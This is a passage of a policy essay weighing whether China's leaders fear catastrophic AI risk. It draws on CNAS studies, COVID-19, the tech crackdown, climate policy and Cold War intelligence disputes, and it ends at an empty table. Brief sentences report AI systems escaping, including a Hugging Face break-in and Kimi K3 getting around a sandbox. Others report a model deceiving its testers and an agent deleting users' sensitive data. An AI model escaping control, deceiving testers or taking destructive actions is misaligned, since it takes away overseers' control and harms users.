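Others argue that the same regime will make China handle AI worse. The Foreign Affairs article *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023) opens with the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Although the nuclear arms race could have ended the world, the worst nuclear catastrophe of that period came from a flawed reactor, operators' mistakes and what the article calls "authoritarian crisis bungling". According to the CNAS (2023) page about it, the article also claims that Beijing's use of AI against the Uyghurs already amounts to a catastrophe. On that view, a state can do enormous harm even with AI it fully controls.

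Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers developed the argument in *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a longer study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). The study defines a catastrophe as an event that demands the highest level of state response and whose effects are at first unmanageable or mismanaged. A government that mishandles a disaster can therefore turn it into a catastrophe. The study calls the "outsized likelihood" of AI catastrophes originating in China perhaps the most underappreciated feature of the risk. It attributes that likelihood to the Party's push to accelerate AI, its record of mismanaging crises, and its censorship of information about accidents.

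Drexel and Withers compare China's drive to lead the world in AI by 2030 with earlier state campaigns that ended badly, including the Great Leap Forward, the commercial satellite launch industry and some Belt and Road construction projects. They think China's record in space and biotechnology also points to a higher chance of catastrophe. They cite COVID-19 and a 2022 Ipsos survey in which the Chinese public was the most optimistic about AI. They add that countries slightly behind in a technology race have historically taken the greatest risks to catch up, so America's lead could make a Chinese accident more likely.

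The study does not quantify the "outsized likelihood", and some of its examples are more relevant than others. The Great Leap Forward famine happened under Mao, more than sixty years ago. China has also managed some dangerous technologies well. Its airlines had no major fatal crash between August 2010 and March 2022. Democracies hide technological danger too. The Japanese parliament's investigation of the Fukushima nuclear accident blamed collusion between the plant's operator and its regulators.

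Matt Sheehan gave a partial answer in a piece for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), two months after the study appeared. He found "mounting evidence" that China shared concerns about extreme risks, first among elite scientists and then in top policy circles. This weakens the claim that China has a careless safety culture, but it doesn't address censorship, since scientists who worry about accidents may still be punished for reporting them.

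Events since 2024 offer mixed evidence for CNAS's view. The Hugging Face break-in, the best-known AI escape so far, came from an American company, as one might expect while American models are more capable. But OpenAI published a report on it. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got around a sandbox at a British institute, so the public evidence about it came from outside China. CNAS may therefore be right about secrecy even if it is wrong about where the first catastrophe will happen.

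### COVID-19

China's early handling of COVID-19 is the precedent that best supports CNAS. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned fellow doctors in a private chat about patients with a SARS-like illness. Four days later the police made him sign a statement that he had spread false information. On 11 January 2020 scientists in Shanghai published the virus's genome without official permission, and the authorities closed their laboratory the next day. Officials did not publicly confirm that the virus spread between people until 20 January. On 23 January they sealed off Wuhan, a city of about 11 million.

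The lockdown makes people confident that the Party could contain a rogue AI, but it came more than three weeks after Li's warning. An engineer who caught a Chinese model deceiving its testers might face a choice like Li's, and a delay of a few weeks could matter far more with software that copies itself. People who fear the Party's anger can keep bad news from leaders who would want to act on it. Schaefer predicts that China would close itself off after a serious AI incident, in which case other countries would also learn of the danger late.

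COVID-19 also provides some evidence for the control argument. Once China's leaders had recognised the threat, they kept strict controls in place for almost three years at great economic cost, so they will evidently make large sacrifices against a danger they can see. However, losing control of AI may cause no harm as visible as full hospitals until it is too late to respond.

### The campaign against technology companies

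The Party has also been willing to hurt China's most successful companies. In November 2020 regulators stopped the record share sale of Ant Group, a payments company affiliated with Alibaba, two days before trading was due to start. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised China's financial regulators less than two weeks earlier. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market power.

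In their 2025 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and Sheehan call 2020 to late 2022 the "Crackdown Era", when the Party reasserted control over technology companies. The campaign is good evidence against the claim that Beijing would never sacrifice a national champion. If Xi decided that an AI company threatened his authority, he could probably stop it faster than an American president could.

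But the campaign was aimed at companies and their owners, whom the government could force to comply. It also ended when growth became more urgent and the government loosened restrictions to help the economy, in the period from 2022 that Singer and Sheehan call the "Catch-Up Era". The government could keep up its pressure on companies for only about two years, so it may find it hard to hold back AI for longer while an American rival is ahead.

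### How climate change became China's problem

Kyle Chan's *How China became climate-pilled* (2026) offers a more hopeful precedent from climate policy. China helped found the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body on the subject, in 1988, but for years it resisted binding limits on its emissions. Chan explains that the country was short of energy. In the 1980s and 1990s, peak demand for electricity often exceeded supply by 10 to 20 percent. Some Chinese commentators also described a "low-carbon conspiracy" by the West to hold back China's development, much as state newspapers now describe American calls to slow AI.

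Chan thinks attitudes changed in the mid-2000s, when twelve government agencies spent four years studying how climate change would affect China itself. They reported in 2006 that it was already threatening the country's ecosystems and food supply. After clean technology became a core part of the Five-Year Plan in 2011, the conspiracy theories largely disappeared, possibly with the censors' help. Chan thinks the concern is genuine because China has worked hard to move away from coal even though it has plenty. He concludes that Chinese policymakers could come to take large-scale AI risks seriously without expecting superintelligence soon, provided they see those risks as a domestic problem rather than a foreign demand.

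The precedent makes a change of mind on AI plausible, but it shouldn't be very reassuring. China's own assessment came eighteen years after the panel was founded. In 2007, a year after that assessment, President Hu Jintao was still insisting that rich countries should cut emissions first, and China's emissions kept rising for well over a decade. Clean technology also gave China huge new industries and reduced its dependence on imported oil. Holding back a frontier model would offer no comparable benefit, although making models safer might help to sell them.

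By November 2026 there were signs that the Party had started to see loss of control as more than a foreign idea. jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that the *Qiushi* article on an intelligence explosion warned that AI could develop goals contrary to human expectations and threaten human survival. The article did not call for a slowdown. Z.ai wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist described recursive self-improvement as "a very plain idea". If the Party's desire for control reliably led to restraint, it should have worried about these plans first, but it has not publicly stopped either company. That desire is a possible motive for caution, but it is not enough to predict that China's leaders will act cautiously.

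## The Cold War dispute over Soviet beliefs about nuclear war

Outsiders cannot check most predictions about China's leaders, because those leaders debate in secret. Americans had the same problem in the 1970s, when they disagreed over whether Soviet leaders dreaded nuclear war or thought they could win one. That dispute is the closest precedent for judging whether a rival fears a catastrophe. The evidence on it is now much better than the evidence on China, because after the Cold War some Soviet generals told an American researcher what they had believed.

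### Team B and the case that Moscow expected to win

American nuclear policy in the 1970s owed much to mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither superpower would attack because each could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. The annual National Intelligence Estimate on Soviet strategic forces mostly assumed that Soviet missiles, like American ones, were meant to deter an attack.

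In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then head of the CIA, let outsiders challenge the agency's estimate of the Soviet threat. A presidential advisory board had pushed for this because it suspected the agency of underrating the threat. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led the group on Soviet objectives, which is usually called Team B. Its members already took a darker view of Soviet aims than the agency did. The CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* says the purpose was to find out whether the data could reasonably support a more threatening interpretation, which is easier to show than that the interpretation was the most likely one.

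Team B's report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), began by criticizing how analysts judged Soviet intentions. Satellites and listening devices could show which weapons the Soviet Union had but not what it wanted them for. Analysts filled the gap by assuming that Soviet leaders would behave as Americans would in their place, a mistake the team called "mirror-imaging". In *Team B*, Pipes (1986) compared the problem to watching a man buy a knife without knowing whether he is a chef or the leader of a street gang.

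To judge what the Soviet nuclear arsenal was for, Pipes relied on what Soviet officers wrote for each other, mainly in the journal *Military Thought*. He reasoned that censorship was so strict that every article expressed an official view. He gave little weight to what Soviet scientists told American colleagues at friendly conferences, because he thought they said what the Americans wanted to hear. The journal's articles were about how to win wars and left out mutual assured destruction. Soviet weapons programmes seemed consistent with those articles. By Pipes's count, Moscow deployed eleven new strategic systems in the 1970s and Washington deployed one. Moscow also invested in civil defence, which made little sense if each side meant to leave its population exposed.

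Team B wrote that the Soviet leadership "seems to have concluded that nuclear war could be fought and won". Pipes made the argument publicly in July 1977 in *Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War*, an article in *Commentary*. He described a Soviet doctrine of striking first when war looked imminent, aiming at the enemy's weapons and keeping a numerical advantage. He also thought that a country that had lost some 20 million people in the Second World War might be able to bear losses that Americans would regard as the end of their society. That October, according to The Harvard Crimson's *U.S. Defense* (1977), he told an audience at Harvard that most members of the Carter administration wrongly accepted the theory of mutual destruction.

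The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* found some of the outsiders' criticisms valid, especially on technical questions. But it objected that the group assessing Soviet objectives reflected "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion".

Team B's conclusion still influenced American war plans. One of its members told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that the Carter administration at first rejected the conclusion but then set up a panel that reached much the same view. President Carter responded with PD-59, a directive that changed American planning for nuclear war. Soviet beliefs mattered to this planning because threatening to destroy a rival's cities may not be enough to deter it if it believes it can win.

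### Garthoff and Arnett reply

Raymond Garthoff, a diplomat who had served on the American delegation to the first strategic arms talks, answered in 1978 with *Mutual Deterrence and Strategic Arms Limitation in Soviet Policy*, in *International Security*. He too used *Military Thought*, but found articles in it acknowledging that either superpower could destroy the other, no matter which struck first. He also gave more weight than Pipes to the political leaders, since they would decide whether to go to war.

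Those leaders had also signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which tightly limited missile defences and left most Soviet cities open to an American attack. A government that planned to survive and win a nuclear war should have been very reluctant to sign it. Pipes could answer that the Soviet Union kept the missile defences around Moscow and went on building air defences and shelters. The treaty was therefore strong but not conclusive evidence that Soviet leaders had no such plan.

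Robert Arnett (1979) argued in *Soviet Attitudes Towards Nuclear War* that Western readers conflated several beliefs. When Soviet writers repeated Clausewitz's line that war continues politics by other means, they meant that a nuclear war would have political causes, not that it would be a sensible way to pursue political aims. They also wrote that socialism would prevail, but its final victory was part of their ideology, and an officer could hardly write that a war would end it. A plan to win also doesn't show that the planners expect to win, because an army has to prepare for a war and plan to win it even if it thinks the war would be ruinous.

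Soviet war plans were weak evidence, in the sense used earlier for Chinese signals, because Moscow would have produced them under either theory. Pipes needed evidence of actions that a frightened leadership would have been unlikely to take.

Each camp considered much of the other's evidence propaganda. Pipes thought reassuring Soviet statements were meant for foreigners. These included Leonid Brezhnev's description of nuclear war as "unwinnable" and "madness", quoted in Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions*, and his 1982 pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. The New York Review of Books credited Garthoff and the former diplomat George Kennan with showing that the belligerent statements were also largely propaganda, meant for Soviet readers. This is a problem for the usual rule in reading Communist texts, that what officials write for each other is more honest than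 what they tell foreigners. Officials can also say things they don't believe to a domestic audience, to keep up morale or show loyalty.

The two camps agreed on more than their quarrel suggested. *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (2023), an online summary of what appears to be another American intelligence paper, lists as a point of agreement that Moscow had not accepted the doctrine of mutual assured destruction, which implied that a certain level of force was enough. A government could reject that idea and keep building missiles while still regarding nuclear war as suicide. Fritz Ermarth, an American intelligence analyst, explained in the CIA's *Contrasts in American and Soviet Strategic Thought* that the Soviets also saw their effort to be able to survive and defeat the main enemy as a way to prevent the war.

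### What Soviet officials said later

As the Soviet Union collapsed, John Hines, a former US Army officer who had spent years analysing Soviet strategy for the American government, began asking Soviet planners what they had thought. He published the results in a Pentagon-funded study with two colleagues, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), and in his doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995). The thesis contains interviews with 22 people from the Soviet side, including General Staff officers, weapons designers and military analysts. Hines also interviewed seven Americans, including two former defence secretaries, and compared all the interviews with American assessments from the time.

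Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, summarise the findings, which count against Pipes on the central question. A 1968 Soviet Defence Ministry study showed that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. The General Staff similarly concluded in 1981 that any nuclear use would be catastrophic. Official ideology held that the country could survive a nuclear war, but no one in the leadership believed it. A general recalled a 1972 exercise at which Brezhnev heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 percent of industry. When Brezhnev had to press a button, he trembled and asked the defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise.

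Team B was right about some things, though. The interviewees confirmed that Moscow had sought superiority, especially in land-based missiles. The military also wanted the option of striking first if it saw an American attack coming, and kept that option until Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. Hines describes officers who preferred a first strike on purely military grounds but were deeply pessimistic about achieving one, so they prepared mostly to retaliate. American officials who came to play down the chance of a pre-emptive strike were therefore making a dangerous mistake, because in a crisis they might have taken a step that provoked one.

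Almost all the interviewees had believed that the United States was preparing to strike first. Soviet analysts had seen in satellite photographs that American missile silos had little protection and stood close together, and concluded that missiles so easy to destroy must be meant for a first strike. Like Team B, they wrongly inferred the enemy's intentions from its weapons.

The interviews also suggest that Soviet weapons were a poor guide to Soviet intentions. Defence factories delivered more missiles than the armed services asked for, and industry officials resisted cuts to protect jobs. Americans who saw the growing arsenal took it as a sign of aggressive plans. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not fully persuaded that the industrialists had so much power. If the interviewees were right, a wave of new AI data centres or military contracts in China may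 likewise reflect what companies and local officials want to sell, and outsiders may learn little from it about what Xi thinks of the risk.

This evidence has its own weaknesses. Elderly men were recalling events from up to thirty years before, and officers from the losing side had reason to present themselves as cautious. The sample is also lopsided, because General Andrian Danilevich and the analyst Vitalii Tsygichko account for 13 of the 40 Soviet interview records in the thesis. The interviewees sometimes contradicted each other on facts. Danilevich said the Soviet Union had explored a system for launching missiles automatically but stopped because it was too dangerous and unreliable. Others said the military had deployed it, for use only in a crisis.

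Even so, the main finding is hard to dismiss, because the interviewees recalled not just feelings but studies and exercises that had given the leadership specific reasons for fear. The American officials whom Hines questioned generally agreed that Moscow had not considered nuclear war winnable. According to *Team B*, an online encyclopedia article, Garthoff later wrote that virtually all of Team B's criticisms had proved wrong. That is fair on whether Moscow believed it could win a nuclear war, but too sweeping if it covers the Soviet quest for superiority, which the interviewees confirmed.

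### The war scare of 1983

Some years after Team B, American intelligence again misjudged Soviet fear, this time about whether Moscow really expected an attack. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main objective was not to miss the enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare* reports that the text of his speech turned up in the KGB archives in Ukraine. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and the Soviet military put some of its aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert.

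In May 1984 the US intelligence agencies produced a special estimate on Soviet alarm about war. They strongly believed that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent war. Moscow was campaigning against new American missiles in western Europe, and talk of war helped the campaign, so propaganda seemed to explain much of what Soviet officials were saying.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which had pressed for Team B, reviewed the evidence in 1990 and disagreed with the 1984 judgments, which it called overconfident. It judged that at least some Soviet leaders had truly feared an American strike, perhaps under cover of an exercise. The government kept this review secret until 2015. Historians still dispute how dangerous the episode was. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Simon Miles, 2020) argues that the Soviet leadership did not panic over Able Archer and that the two sides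 were not close to war.

Miles's argument is about how close war was. Andropov's instruction is still good evidence of Soviet fear, because he gave it in secret to the people who would have to act on it. The 1984 estimate wrongly treated propaganda and fear as alternatives. Moscow had a reason to publicize alarm whether or not it felt any, so its public statements aren't evidence either way. The same is true of the *Global Times* editorials on AI.

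### A treaty and a secret weapons programme

The Soviet biological weapons programme, by contrast, is a warning against relying on a government's public commitments. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. It was one of the three governments that held the treaty's official documents. Within about two years it had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that hid much of a weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people.

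In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system that could have exposed it earlier.

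The case does not show whether Soviet leaders feared biological weapons. They may have signed the treaty because it looked good and nobody could check whether they complied. Fear would not necessarily have made them comply, because a government that fears a weapon and believes its enemy is secretly building it has a strong reason to build it too. Soviet scientists who worked on the programme later said they had assumed the Americans were also cheating, although President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969.

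Sverdlovsk also bears on the argument that a ruling party will be careful with anything that could escape its control. The Soviet Communist Party prized control as much as the Chinese one does, but an accident in its programme killed Soviet citizens. The party concealed the cause and kept the programme going for more than a decade afterwards.

### Using the precedent for China

The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) defends Team B and argues that some of the faults Team B identified, including mirror-imaging, still distort American assessments of adversaries. That warning applies to both sides of the AI debate. Max Tegmark's hopes for Chinese caution depend on a kind of mirror-imaging, and so does the belief that Beijing must be racing to AGI because Silicon Valley is.

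As secretary of state in 1977, Henry Kissinger dismissed Team B's work as an attempt to sabotage arms control. In *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), he and the political scientist Graham Allison cited the arms talks between Washington and Moscow as a reason for the United States and China to start discussing AI. The interviews partly support their argument, since they show that a hostile, secretive Communist government did share the fear the talks depended on. The biological programme suggests that shared fear would not have been enough without some way to check compliance.

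The argument from PLA doctrine closely resembles Team B's method. Soviet officers wrote about winning a war that their superiors thought nobody could win. PLA doctrine on battlefield AI would look much the same whether China's leaders were as worried about AI as Brezhnev was about nuclear war or much less worried.

Hines also noticed that much of the evidence was deeply ambiguous, and that both camps of American analysts he had worked with in the 1980s attacked people who pointed this out more fiercely than they attacked each other. He was drawn into the dispute himself. To counter the belief that Moscow would use nuclear weapons almost casually, he stressed how much the Soviet military had improved its plans for conventional war. Some officials wrongly concluded that he thought the Soviets were preparing to start such a war. An analyst today who emphasises Chinese worries about AI to correct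 a caricature risks being misread in a similar way.

### Where the comparison fails

Soviet leaders knew from Hiroshima and hundreds of nuclear tests what the weapons did, and their staffs could work out how many people an American attack would kill. Even so, their fear took time to develop. Hines's chronology labels the years from 1960 to 1965 "nuclear euphoria" and the following decade a "descent to earth". China's leaders have not seen AI kill people on anything like the scale of Hiroshima, and no official can give Xi a casualty estimate for loss of control that other experts would accept. The Soviet precedent is therefore a weak reason to think that China's leaders are already as frightened as Brezhnev was, but a better reason to think that their views could change within a few years if the evidence did.

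Experts also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas American and Soviet physicists agreed on what a hydrogen bomb would do to a city. A Soviet leader who claimed to be unafraid was therefore either ignorant or bluffing. A Chinese official who is calm about runaway AI may agree with Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who doubts the danger, so that calm is much weaker evidence of bad faith than a Soviet leader's would have been.

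The danger from AI also differs from the danger of nuclear weapons. A nuclear missile has to be launched, whether by a person or a faulty system, and Moscow mainly feared that the enemy would launch one. An AI that escaped its developers could harm its own country first, with no enemy involved. If China believed in this danger, it would have a reason to be careful even if it distrusted Washington completely, a reason the Soviet Union did not have with its missiles. But China could not reduce the danger by threatening to retaliate, as both superpowers did with nuclear weapons, because there might be nobody to threaten.

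Private companies build most frontier AI in both China and America, whereas the Soviet state owned its missile factories. Outsiders may therefore learn less from Xi's beliefs about what Z.ai or DeepSeek will do next than they could have learned from Brezhnev's about Soviet missiles. The contrast is only partial, because Brezhnev's defence industry often got its way against the military, and Xi has shown that he can force a technology company to obey.

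AI systems are also harder to count than missiles. American satellites could photograph missile silos, and the arms treaties of the 1970s relied on this ability. A copy of an AI model fits on a few disks, and a data centre that trains a dangerous system looks from above like one that runs shopping websites. Analysts of Chinese AI have far less hard data than the CIA had, so they depend even more on the kinds of speeches, journals and private conversations that Americans misread in the Soviet case.

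## How Western assessments changed from 2017 to 2026

No Chinese leader has shown Western analysts where their assessments of China's views on AI risk were wrong, as retired Soviet officers eventually did for American analysts. But the dates of Western assessments offer a partial check on how analysts reached them. An assessment might change because of new facts about China, changes in AI, or changes in Western politics. If Chinese evidence was available for years before anyone drew a conclusion from it, something other than China probably prompted the change.

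### 2017 to 2022: a contest over capability

China's State Council published its national AI plan on 20 July 2017. Twelve days later, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) explained it to English-speaking readers in *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI*. The plan called for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI, but the risks they found in it were mainly lost jobs, economic insecurity and social instability. Rogier Creemers compared the plan to a Santa's list and warned against reading it as a bid for world domination, because it focused mainly on problems at home, such as health care for an ageing population. Elsa Kania thought China might overtake the United States, and she published a longer study that November about war.

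None of them discussed machines escaping human control, which was reasonable when the most famous AI system played Go. Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford, did look for Chinese concern about AI safety. His *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) listed four myths, one of which was that China hardly discussed the subject. His best evidence was a book by Tencent's research institute and CAICT, the state think tank, which called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. But the book also urged China to lead on AI ethics to seize the strategic high ground, so it could be used to support either of today's readings of Chinese motives.

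Ding also counted Chinese participation in Western safety work and found almost none. Only one of the more than 150 people at a 2017 conference on beneficial AI in Asilomar, California, worked for a Chinese institution, Baidu. Of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed an open letter against autonomous weapons, three were at Chinese institutions, all in Hong Kong. These numbers show how little contact there was, but they are weak evidence of Chinese indifference, because Westerners organised the conference and wrote the letter.

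The sincerity of Chinese warnings about AI became an explicit question in 2019. Gregory Allen had made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 to meet officials, military researchers and executives. Fu Ying, who later presented CnAISDA in Paris, was already saying publicly that AI threatened mankind and that countries should cooperate to prevent this. A scholar at a PLA think tank privately told Allen that he favoured something like arms control. In CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), Allen nevertheless concluded that most Chinese leaders thought military AI was inevitable and were pursuing it aggressively. He didn't take this as proof of bad faith, because countries have often lamented an arms race while taking part in it. The fear he described was mainly of accidental war, not runaway AI.

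Few prominent American assessments in the next few years pursued his question. China Leadership Monitor describes a debate about who was ahead. Graham Allison and Eric Schmidt emphasised China's investment and start-ups. The National Security Commission on AI counted highly cited papers and warned that China was poised to overtake the United States in developing new AI.

### 2023: the year of ChatGPT

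Some Chinese scientists had already begun to worry that AI could cause a catastrophe. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Matt Sheehan, 2024) points to a 2021 paper co-written by Wen Gao, the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI. The paper described an AI that improves itself until it far surpasses people, and warned that without countermeasures the result would "inevitably be catastrophic." That September, an expert committee of China's science ministry asked developers to keep AI under human control at all times. The paper showed what one influential scientist thought, and the committee's document was not binding, so neither would have justified a confident conclusion about Beijing's views. Both had little effect on the Western debate until ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made the question seem urgent.

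The first prominent answer was pessimistic. In May 2023, the same month that Chinese scientists signed the statement on extinction risk from AI, Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley published *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*. They relied largely on China's record with other technologies. That record had not changed since ChatGPT, but AI had become powerful enough to make it look relevant, and Washington had begun restricting China's supply of advanced chips. A newsletter's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI* suggested that the chip limits might make an AI disaster less likely.

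In October, Concordia AI published its first comprehensive report on AI safety in China, which gave English-speaking readers more systematic evidence to argue over than the few quotations they had before. Concordia found that expert discussion of frontier risks had become mainstream within a year. It also found that the government had built regulatory tools it could use against those risks but wasn't yet using them that way, and that the companies were largely passive.

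China signed the Bletchley Declaration a few weeks later. Sheehan thought this was significant but not conclusive, because Chinese officials also feared that other countries would shut them out of writing the rules.

### 2024: doomers and racers

Specialists who read different Chinese texts formed different impressions. In *Chinese Assessments of AI* (April 2024), Arcesati and Creemers discussed four newly translated documents and found worries about political content, American dominance and mass unemployment. In one of the documents, Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister who had represented China at Bletchley, wrote about people and machines working together in a new industrial revolution. Creemers thought that Beijing put risk management first but was mainly concerned with threats to the regime.

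In August The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) gave a more hopeful assessment. It reported that China's own "doomers", people who think AI could destroy humanity, were increasingly influential. Xi had written to Andrew Yao in June to praise his work on AI. In July a meeting of the Party's Central Committee, the Third Plenum, called for a system to oversee AI safety. A study guide for officials, which Xi was said to have edited, told them to abandon growth that sacrificed safety. But the magazine also found that most security officials thought falling behind America was the bigger risk, and that disagreements had pushed a planned AI law off the government's agenda.

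Sheehan's article appeared two days later and used the same plenum as its main evidence. He noted that the document dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section, so the oversight system was probably meant for more than censorship. The follow-up documents were less clear. An official explainer discussed jobs and privacy, while an article in *People's Daily* called for "frontier safety technology".

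Sheehan is the clearest case of a Western analyst whose view changed with the evidence. According to him, for most of the previous five years nobody could tell whether Chinese scientists or policymakers shared the fear of extreme risks. He now thought they did. The two August articles relied on the same plenum, and The Economist quoted Sheehan, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

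Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had reached a very different conclusion in June. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he told Americans to assume they would face "a full-throated Chinese AGI effort". He expected the Party to take notice as AI began to automate software engineering and revenues grew rapidly. He thought China could then build more power stations and data centres than America and steal the algorithms it lacked. His evidence was China's industrial capacity, the weak security of American laboratories and the Party's record of repression, and he admitted he did not know the Party's intentions.

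More evidence that China feared AGI would not have reassured him, because he thought a government that believed in AGI enough to fear it would also believe that a few months' delay could leave it permanently behind. He therefore called a safety treaty "fanciful". Sheehan also considered binding agreements unlikely, but thought the two countries might cooperate on narrow technical problems. Sihao Huang, a policy fellow at RAND, took a position between them on the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. He wanted America to keep its lead through export controls and use the time to talk to China.

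The predictions of 2024 have a mixed record:

- Sheehan said a Chinese counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes would be a strong signal, and The Economist quoted him as saying that China would probably create one. China launched CnAISDA six months later, but without the resources that would have made it a strong signal.
- The Economist thought the plenum might lead to restrictions on AI research. China is not publicly known to have imposed any because of catastrophic risk.
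- Aschenbrenner was right that AI's progress would draw more attention to AGI in Beijing, and the two governments have not agreed to slow down. China has not outbuilt America in data centres, though. In September 2026 Thompson described it as significantly behind in both computing power and construction.

Critics also objected that Aschenbrenner's prediction could be self-fulfilling. *Against Aschenbrenner* argued that describing AI as a struggle for national survival makes the dangerous race he predicted more likely. If so, a later Chinese push for AGI would be poor evidence that he had been right about Beijing, because American policy would have helped cause it.

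### 2025: DeepSeek and the missing race

DeepSeek's R1 showed in January 2025 that a Chinese company could come close to the best American models. It revealed almost nothing about China's fears about AI, but people in Washington could easily see it as part of a race with China. The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China’s plan to beat America in the AI race* reports that in May Vice President JD Vance said America might find itself "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI" if it paused over safety.

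Many China specialists replied that Americans were racing against a country with a different goal. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presented the dispute as a dialogue between a believer and a sceptic. In September 2025 an essay in The Wire China, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, made the sceptic's case that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent and that the top leaders had not made it a national target. AEI's *China’s AI Strategy* similarly found that most delegates to China's annual political meetings considered AGI a distant goal, although some had called for an AGI "moonshot" the year before.

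The sceptics had good evidence about officials but much weaker evidence about companies, so the claim that Chinese laboratories weren't seeking AGI was doubtful even when it was most popular. Kyle Chan's newsletter, High Capacity, pointed out that official documents used "AGI" almost interchangeably with "AI", while leading figures in Chinese companies openly said they wanted to build AGI. Huey-Meei Chang, a CSET researcher, had told the US Senate about a July 2022 study that identified ten major Chinese efforts to reach AGI through large language models. According to Concordia, the head of the start-up Baichuan had compared AGI's potential to cause human extinction to that of nuclear bombs in June 2024.

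Within weeks of the Wire China essay, Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* reached the opposite conclusion. It quoted Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, who had just called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. It argued that the state builds computing centres and sets standards while companies pursue the breakthroughs, so the Party can take part in a race without announcing one. That is a fair warning against relying on official targets alone. But it comes close to treating every company's ambition as state policy, and another Jamestown article, *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism*, described academics, engineers and commentators who increasingly questioned the enthusiasm of the government's pro-AI advisers.

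The claim that China wasn't pursuing AGI undermined the argument that America had to race China to build it. But the claim was also awkward for people who hoped China would cooperate on preventing catastrophe, because leaders who didn't expect AGI would have little reason to fear losing control of it.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, was relieved by China's apparent lack of interest in AGI. In December 2025 he said on a podcast, in a passage quoted by ChinaTalk, that China did not seem "that AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI was coming and worth an all-out effort. He worried that if this changed, China might take dangerous steps to catch up after starting late.

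### 2026: the claim weakens

It began to change within months. China's new Five-Year Plan called on the country to "explore pathways" towards AGI, which falls far short of a crash programme, but critics could no longer say that the leadership had left AGI out of national planning. Developments in the companies were more telling. The leaked transcript of DeepSeek's investor meeting in May showed its founder's commitment to AGI, and Martin Chorzempa noted that Moonshot had named AGI as a goal and that other laboratories had discussed recursive self-improvement on calls with investors. Thompson reports that Chinese researchers were also publishing more papers on what they called "L5" AI, which could govern its own improvement without human intervention.

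Some of this behaviour was new, and some was old but only now noticed by Western readers. Liang Wenfeng, for example, had talked about AGI in interviews since 2024. The claim remained most credible in a narrower form, that China was not in the kind of race Washington imagined. Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepted that the competition was real but questioned whether the first country to reach AGI would win a permanent advantage.

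Western assessments of how much China fears AI were also changing, though not all in the same direction. By March 2026, The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* described China as much more optimistic about AI than the West. A month later, *Technological trade-offs* (2026) explained why China's government was worried. Hundreds of people had queued outside Tencent's Shenzhen headquarters to install an AI agent called OpenClaw, and some users then found that it had deleted sensitive data. The two articles are compatible, because an enthusiastic public can give a government more to worry about. Neither shows much about whether Chinese leaders feared a catastrophe.

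The evidence from September was mixed. Chen Yixin's essay, the new safety framework and the Foreign Ministry's attack on American "fearmongering" all appeared within two days. Readers who focused on the ministry's attack concluded that China rejected safety, while those who focused on the framework concluded that China shared the American fear. The first group was mostly judging whether China would accept an American slowdown, and the second whether it believed in the danger.

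In November, the *Qiushi* article on an intelligence explosion strengthened the second verdict. Sheehan had still described China's political leaders in September as unconvinced that AGI was close, but he reportedly recognised how unusual the article's language was. He was again responding to the evidence, though he did not reverse his view.

The cycle of control and growth that Singer and Sheehan describe is another reason why careful assessments can later seem wrong, since an analyst may accurately describe a phase that then ends.

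### Did the verdicts follow China or America?

If Western assessments followed Chinese behaviour, they should have changed soon after important Chinese evidence appeared. Sometimes they did.

| Chinese evidence | When it appeared | When it began to shift Western assessments |
|---|---|---|
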